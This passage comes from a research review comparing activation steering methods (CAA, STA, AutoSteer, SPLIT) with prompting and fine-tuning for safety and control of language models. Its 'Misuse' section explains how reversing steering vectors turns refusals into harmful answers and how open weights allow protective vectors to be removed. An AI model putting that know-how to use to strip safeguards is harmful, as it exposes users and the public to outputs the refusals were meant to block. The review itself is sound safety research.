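STA gave the best defence on all three models, but plain CAA achieved most of the gain. On Gemma-2-9B-it, it accounted for 11 of the 14 points. STA also lowered maths scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points, while CAA kept them within a point of where they started.

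Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor, citing a drop in average general ability from only 51.04 to 49.12 on Gemma-2-9B-it. That average combines two percentages with a fluency score of about 5, which makes the loss in maths look smaller than it was. The maths results do not fit their broader claim that selecting atoms gives finer control with fewer side effects. A fairer test would lower the strength of STA until it matched CAA on maths, then compare the two on safety.

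The team also compared steering with further training. On the pretrained Gemma model, STA scored far above DPO, which reached 69.76%. On Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO reached 98.47% and left the maths score almost unchanged at 75.36%. The team writes that supervised fine-tuning also beats steering on this model, but in their table it scores 94.62%, below both CAA and STA. Steering has an advantage when examples are scarce. With four pairs of answers, it raised the pretrained model's defence rate on SafeEdit from 62.30% to 74.60%.

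STA's lead over CAA disappeared in EasyEdit2's own test. Xu and colleagues computed vectors from 2,000 modified online comments, ran Gemma-2-9B on 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the outputs with an automatic toxicity classifier. CAA scored 64.72%, STA 63.55% and the unsteered model 58.29%. With 1,200 prompts, the gap of about one point between CAA and STA could easily be chance, so the test does not show that CAA is better. A third method, LM-Steer, which transforms the model's output word vectors, scored 63.8%. On a test of positive sentiment, CAA and STA were level at 72.76% and 72.78%. These results suggest that the advantage of choosing atoms depends on the training examples and the test.

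STA also needs a published SAE for the model it steers, because the team did not train its own. EasyEdit2 reports no STA result for its other test model, Qwen2.5-7B.

### Steering against prompting

Wang and colleagues argue that steering is a more robust way to make a model safer than prompting it to be safe. The group's main evidence in 2025 was a comparison on Gemma-2-9B-it, in which a hand-written safety prompt raised the average defence rate to 88.58% and an automatically generated one raised it to 87.24%. Both rates were well below those of CAA and STA, even though the team tried each prompt in several positions and reported the best result.

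To address the objection that a better prompt might exist, the team converted the prompts themselves into steering vectors. They ran the model on a prompt followed by a space, then on the space alone, and recorded the hidden state at the space in both runs. They used CAA or STA to turn the difference between the two states into a vector. These vectors defended the model significantly better than the prompts they came from.

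The proposed explanation involves attention, which a model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Earlier research suggests that jailbreaks work partly by reducing the model's attention to the harmful question they contain. The team found that steering increased this attention more than prompting did and kept it steadier across different attacks. They suggest that a prompt's influence may fade as it passes through the layers, whereas a vector acts directly at a chosen layer. This is plausible, but the measurements show only that attention and refusals rose together. To establish the cause, researchers would have to increase attention alone and see whether refusals also increased.

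The last argument is that steering can change the defence rate over a wider range than prompting. The unsteered model defended against 70.37% of attacks on SafeEdit. When the team added up to 16 good or bad examples to the prompt, the rate ranged from 58.80% to 83.40%. With steering strengths from −10 to 10, it ranged from 16.60% to 100%.

The top of that range is misleading because fluency dropped sharply at strengths above 5, where the defence rate reached 100%. Below −8, where the model should have been least safe, the rate also rose back to 100% because the model was repeating harmless tokens. Dong and colleagues found the same failure in models edited with DINM. The team recommends strengths from 0 to 6, although fluency started to collapse at about 5 in its own results.

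The prompts were also weak baselines. The automatic prompt used a template from a different task, which included an instruction to mention a given concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". The team left out prompts with 128 or 256 examples, which are known to shift behaviour much further, because of the computation required. A converted prompt also has an adjustable strength that the original lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving the instruction into the hidden state. SteerEval, a 2026 benchmark, addressed the same question with a wider comparison.

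The evidence for STA is weaker outside safety. On a test of whether a model prefers immediate or long-term rewards, the model scored 48 without steering, 64 with prompting, and 74 with either CAA or STA. Selecting atoms therefore brought no improvement over CAA on this test, and the team acknowledges that STA has limited effect on personality.

The team also used CAA to shorten and lengthen the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes out before answering, since no public SAE existed for such reasoning models. They built the vector from one pair of answers to 1 + 1, one short and one long, and tested it on only 20 maths questions, running each five times. At a strength of −2, the model kept repeating its solution until it hit the 3,000-token limit.

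### AxBench and later work on sparse autoencoders

The strongest evidence against SAE steering came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, 2025). *AxBench* tested steering methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer studied. The model had to work a concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A second language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

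Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and the team concluded that SAEs were "not competitive". SAEs also did worse than a simple difference between average hidden states, which is essentially CAA.

The AxBench and STA results can both be right because they test different things. Developers train chat models to follow prompts, so the models are good at tasks like mentioning a bridge on request. In a jailbreak, the safety prompt competes with an attacker's text in the same input, while a steering vector does not. The STA results therefore support steering as a defence against attacks, but not as a general replacement for prompts.

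Later work has improved the results for SAEs but has not shown that they beat prompting. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, selected features by how strongly they affect the model's output. This nearly tripled the SAE scores on AxBench, and at one of two layers it put SAEs ahead of all the other methods that act on hidden states. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with topic tags from Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these features came close to LoRA fine-tuning but did worse than prompting. They tested only topics for which they had found a well-matched feature, which is easier than steering towards any concept a user might name. They consider steering with features a form of "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

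Another method did beat prompts on some tasks. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models to ask particular types of question, such as those about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the best settings outperformed a prompt for five of the seven types, though fluency declined as steering strength rose.

Morise also examined the ten most influential features in a safety test. Six had no direct link to harm or refusal and responded instead to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". This complicates STA's premise that a developer can pick out the atoms for a behaviour, since features that improve safety need not represent anything about safety. *REINS* (2026), another study of SAE steering for refusal, found that some interventions lowered measured harmfulness because the output had collapsed, not because the model had refused.

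### AutoSteer: acting only when a risk appears

CAA and STA change every answer, including answers to harmless questions. *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSteer, which is designed for models that handle both images and text and acts only when it detects a risk. Xu is third of the paper's seven authors, and its lead author is a different Wu from the AxBench author.

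AutoSteer first computes the difference between the hidden states in each of many pairs of similar safe and toxic inputs, then chooses the layer where these differences point most consistently in the same direction. This rule is more careful than DINM's, which is based only on the largest distance. A small classifier, trained on 3,000 toxic and 3,000 safe examples, uses the hidden state at the chosen layer to estimate how likely an input is to be toxic. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, a trained matrix alters the model's output word vectors to favour a refusal. Otherwise the model runs normally.

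On LLaVA-OV-7B, AutoSteer cut the share of successful attacks in one dataset from 60.0% to 4.2% and left accuracy on two tests of general ability unchanged. Steering every answer cut the share to 2.0% and lowered accuracy by a point or less. By these measures, steering selectively helped only a little, although short-answer tests can miss serious damage, as they did with DINM.

AutoSteer's weak point is detection. On a second model, Chameleon-7B, no layer separated toxic images from safe ones well. With toxic images alone, AutoSteer reduced successful attacks only from 52.0% to 43.7%, whereas constant steering reduced them to 29.3%. Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks, but in an outside test, *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) found that it also made the models less useful.

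Selective steering may matter more when a system uses several vectors. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tested a set of safety directions on a small reasoning model. Choosing among them for each prompt reduced the share of unsafe answers by 45 percentage points, while applying them all to every prompt reduced it by 5.

### Misuse

A method that can make a model refuse can also make it comply. EasyEdit2's safety demonstration turns a refusal into a harmful answer because, Xu and colleagues explain, most current models are already safe by default. They call for safety inspections and safeguards whenever people use the toolkit, and raise similar concerns about steering sentiment and personality. In the STA experiments, negative steering strengths cut the share of SafeEdit attacks that Gemma-2-9B-it defended against from 70% to 17%. The AutoSteer team and Morise both warn that users could reverse their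 methods too.

Editing and steering pose somewhat different risks. Someone can maliciously edit a model and share the altered weights with people who may not know they have been changed. A steering vector works only while someone applies it, which requires access to the model's hidden states. A company that hosts its own model can deny users that access, but if the weights are openly released, anyone can add a harmful vector or leave out a protective one. Steering is easy to remove, which is useful to developers but makes it a poor safeguard for open models.

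## Measuring the limits of steering, 2026

In the 2025 experiments, models steered too strongly lost fluency or repeated themselves. Xu's two first-author papers of 2026 measured this decline in quality and tested for the point where control fails. Both list Xu as affiliated with Alibaba as well as Zhejiang University.

### One formula for edits and steering

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from a basic step inside a layer, which multiplies an input h by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. They write each intervention as a change to one or both:

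output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

ΔW and Δb are the changes, and m₁ and m₂ set their strength. The formula covers three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What changes | Shift in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Local weight tuning | W and b | m(ΔWh + Δb) |
| LoRA | W, through two small matrices B and A | mBAh |
| Steering vector | b only | mΔb |

DINM's edit to a single matrix belongs in the first row. Under this formula, a developer can adjust the strength of a weight edit, as with a steering vector, and could store a steering vector permanently as part of b. The remaining difference is that the shift from a weight change depends on the input, while a steering vector adds the same shift every time. The formula alone does not show that the three methods work equally well.

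### Preference and utility

To compare them, the team takes a prompt and two prepared answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They assume that each answer's probability is the product of two factors. Utility is the chance that the model does the task properly, and both answers share it. Preference is how far the model leans towards one answer. With P₊ for the wanted answer and P₋ for the unwanted one, the two measures are

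preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. Preference is ln 3, about 1.10, and utility is ln(0.04/0.96), about −3.18. If stronger steering changed the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference would rise to 2.20 and utility would fall to −4.60. The model would lean further towards praise but would be less likely to write either review.

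This measure of utility is narrow because it counts only two answers, while a prompt has many good ones. If steering led the model to a third review that was just as good, measured utility would fall. The team also computes the probabilities by teacher forcing, the procedure that inflated the scores of edited models, so neither measure reflects text that the model writes freely.

The team varied the steering strength m on Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a personality test, a set of prompts about power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. They trained each kind of intervention with SFT and with RePS, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers. They also tested DiffMean, which is essentially CAA.

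The curves had similar shapes throughout. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero and fell on both sides. The decline can be steep in generated text. In one test from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3 and four at a strength of 5.

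### Why strong steering fails

Xu and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Training leaves a model's hidden states in a limited region, which they call the activation manifold, and the later layers can reliably decode only states in or near it. Steering moves a state along a straight line. A short move changes the model's preference and keeps the state close to the region, but a long one takes it too far away for the later layers to produce sensible text.

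They model this with a validity factor D, which lies between 0 and 1:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility = β′D(m) + c′

m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the region, and L and p control how quickly validity falls with distance from that point. α measures how well the steering vector aligns with the model's preference direction. Utility has no such term because the team assumes steering affects it only through D. The remaining letters are constants.

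This example uses invented values: m₀ = 0, L = 25, p = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0, c = 0, β′ = 3 and c′ = −6.

| Strength | D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −3.21 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.77 | −3.88 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.24 | −4.66 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 2.43 | −5.27 |

The first two units of steering strength raise preference by 0.93 and lower utility by 0.21. Increasing the strength from 10 to 20 raises preference by only 0.19 and lowers utility by 0.61.

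The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with most R² values above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula has eight, because m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths. Other flexible formulas that don't assume a manifold could probably fit such smooth curves too.

In a harder test, the team fitted the curves to training data and used them to predict the results on test data. R² was negative in 12 of 84 cases, meaning a flat line at the average would have predicted better. The worst value was −12.03. Eleven of the 12 failures involved local weight tuning or LoRA, and one involved a steering vector. Some of the failures may be noise, since nine came from AxBench, which had just eight test items per concept. The results still support a regular pattern for steering vectors much better than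 they support a single law for all three interventions.

None of these tests measures how far a steered state lies from the normal region. Work by other groups comes closer:

- *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a generative model of hidden states that can move steered states back towards the region. Adding this step to SAE steering improved the balance between concept strength and fluency.
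- *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with steering along a path fitted to the hidden states. On questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", the fitted path gave outputs closer to those of an unsteered model.

Both results favour the hypothesis more directly than the curve fits do, although the second comes from simple tasks with a built-in order.

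### SPLIT

Xu and colleagues used this analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT, which can train any of the three interventions. With L₊ = −ln P₊ and L₋ = −ln P₋, it minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility as the team defines it. The last term penalises the model until its preference, L₋ − L₊, reaches a margin θ, after which only the first two terms act. If the answers had probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 and the margin were 2, the penalty would be about 0.90γ.

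For the final comparison the models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. These are the harmonic means on AxBench:

| Model and intervention | SFT | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, local weights | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma, vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen, local weights | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
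| Qwen, LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

The team writes that SPLIT consistently scores higher than the other methods, but RePS has the higher harmonic mean in two of the three Gemma settings. The test had only 80 items, so marking a few answers differently could reverse any gap of 0.02 or less. Four of the six gaps between RePS and SPLIT are that small. SPLIT has a clear lead with vectors on Gemma and with LoRA on Qwen.

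SPLIT had the highest concept score in all six settings, but its advantage was less consistent in the overall balance it was designed to improve. Training a vector at all made a larger difference, since the untrained DiffMean vector scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen.

### From steering vectors to weight edits

If steering and editing are two forms of one operation, a developer might find a direction by steering and then build it into the weights. *Steer2Edit* does this separately for each attention head and feed-forward neuron. For a component with weights W and a steering vector v, the change is

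ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, so the edit can move the component's output only along the steering direction. The vector k̂ points along Wᵀv, which represents the inputs that already produce output in that direction. The edit therefore acts strongly on those inputs and weakly on others, whereas an ordinary steering vector acts on all inputs equally.

The size of the edit, λ, depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output. Components with a g near zero get no edit. For example, one possible setting would strengthen a component with a g of 0.5 (λ = 1.5), weaken one with a g of −0.3 (λ = −0.5) and leave one with a g of 0.1 unchanged (λ = 0).

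At matched performance on ordinary tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. Two of the three baselines, including CAA, steered a single layer, so part of the gain could come from intervening in more places. But the third baseline steered every layer and also did worse, which suggests that the choice of components matters. The safety and truthfulness edits mostly changed a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required changes to feed-forward neurons across many layers.

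Attention also matters in factual edits. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how much each part of GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B contributed to the old and new answers before and after an edit. Although ROME and MEMIT write their changes into feed-forward matrices, attention in the middle and later layers was mainly responsible for promoting the new answer. Attention and feed-forward networks together suppressed the old one.

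The team used this finding to build MEGA, which steers those attention layers and leaves the weights unchanged. On 120 single edits to LLaMA2-7B, MEGA averaged 0.95 over five tests, against 0.69 for MEMIT. Most of the lead came from two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact. On a second dataset, which tests related facts and multi-step reasoning, MEGA averaged 0.42 and ROME 0.50. Steering can therefore help a model retain a new fact when a prompt casts doubt on it, without improving the model's reasoning from that fact.

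### SteerEval

A developer also needs to know whether to steer at all when a written prompt might do the job. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared the two on a new benchmark, SteerEval. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, and sets targets at three levels of detail. One personality target is autonomy:

- *Broad:* express autonomy.
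- *Intermediate:* express autonomy through self-directed choice.
- *Fine:* use the word "self-authored".

Each domain has eight concepts at each level, and each concept has 105 samples, for a total of 7,560 samples. Each sample has a question, an answer that matches the concept and one that does not. A language model generated the data, and human reviewers passed 94.1% of the samples they checked.

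The team tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. GPT-4.1-mini's concept scores agreed well with human scores on 432 answers (rank correlation 0.86).

On Gemma, prompting averaged 3.10 without examples and 3.12 with three examples. The best vector method, RePS, averaged 2.56. The gap was wider on the other two models. The averages by level on Gemma show where it comes from:

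| Method (Gemma, three domains) | Broad | Intermediate | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The team's averages by level also include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns. In these averages, DiffMean falls from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the finest, and RePS falls from 2.94 to 1.72. With or without that domain, vectors roughly match prompting on broad targets and fall behind as the targets become more specific.

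The two vector methods failed differently at the finest level. Answers steered with DiffMean remained fluent and followed the instruction, but almost never contained the required wording. For 18 of the 24 fine targets on Gemma, the best strength found was 1, the lowest value reported, so DiffMean was barely steering the model. RePS produced the wording much more often, but its answers were clearly less fluent. The loss of utility described in *Why Steering Works* therefore explains only part of the problem. A constant push in one direction may also be poorly suited to making one exact word appear once.

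### When to steer and when to prompt

These results may not contradict the group's 2025 claim that steering is more robust than prompting, because the tests differ. The 2025 test measured refusals under jailbreak attacks, and refusing is a broad behaviour, the kind that vectors handle best in SteerEval. SteerEval has no attacker whose text competes with the prompt, and Xu and colleagues list safety-critical domains among the areas it leaves out. It also does not test Steering Target Atoms, the method behind the 2025 claim.

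The 2025 result supports using a vector to strengthen one broad safety behaviour when attackers can write part of the prompt. That result is provisional because its safety prompts were weak. The SteerEval result supports prompting as the default for ordinary control of style and personality, especially when the details matter. A vector is a reasonable alternative for a broad trait whose strength the developer wants to adjust.

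Independent work supports the second conclusion. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No method that acts on hidden states beat their prompting baseline at expressing the target concept without causing more side effects overall. When they switched from English prompts to four other languages, steering often still worked, but the side effects tended to get worse. They used jailbreaks only to check whether steering towards other concepts changed the model's defences, so their results do not settle the 2025 question.

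Prompting also outperformed steering when models had to act on their decisions. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model correctly chose to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. With one steering method, Qwen3-8B made the right first decision slightly more often than with prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but it then succeeded in the follow-up less often (16.25% against 24.5%).

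*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a search for CAA settings that changed a behaviour as much as possible while protecting a chosen set of abilities. The resulting vectors clearly outperformed control vectors, but they could still damage abilities outside the protected set. Developers who use steering for safety would therefore need to test the final setting on tasks they did not use to choose it.
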